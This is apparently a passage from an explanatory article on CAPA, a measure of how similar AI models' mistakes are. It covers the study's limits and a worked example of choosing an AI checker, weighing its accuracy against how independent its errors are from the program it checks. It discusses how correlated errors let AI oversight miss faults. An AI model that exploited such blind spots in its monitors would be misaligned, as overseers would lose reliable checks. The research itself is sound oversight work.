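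The trend may differ among newer models, and CAPA will become harder to interpret as models improve. Two models that answered every question correctly would get the highest possible CAPA score, 1, if the answer key contained a single mistake. The study also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and its results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the problems would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

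A developer choosing an AI checker must weigh difference against accuracy. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. One checker is 90 percent accurate and has an error consistency of 0.6 with the program, while another is 80 percent accurate and makes errors independent of the program's. The first would catch between three and four of the ten mistakes and wrongly dispute about as many correct answers. The second would catch eight but wrongly dispute 18. The second checker is more useful if someone can investigate all 26 disputes, but if its verdict is final, the number of correct answers would fall from 90 to 80.
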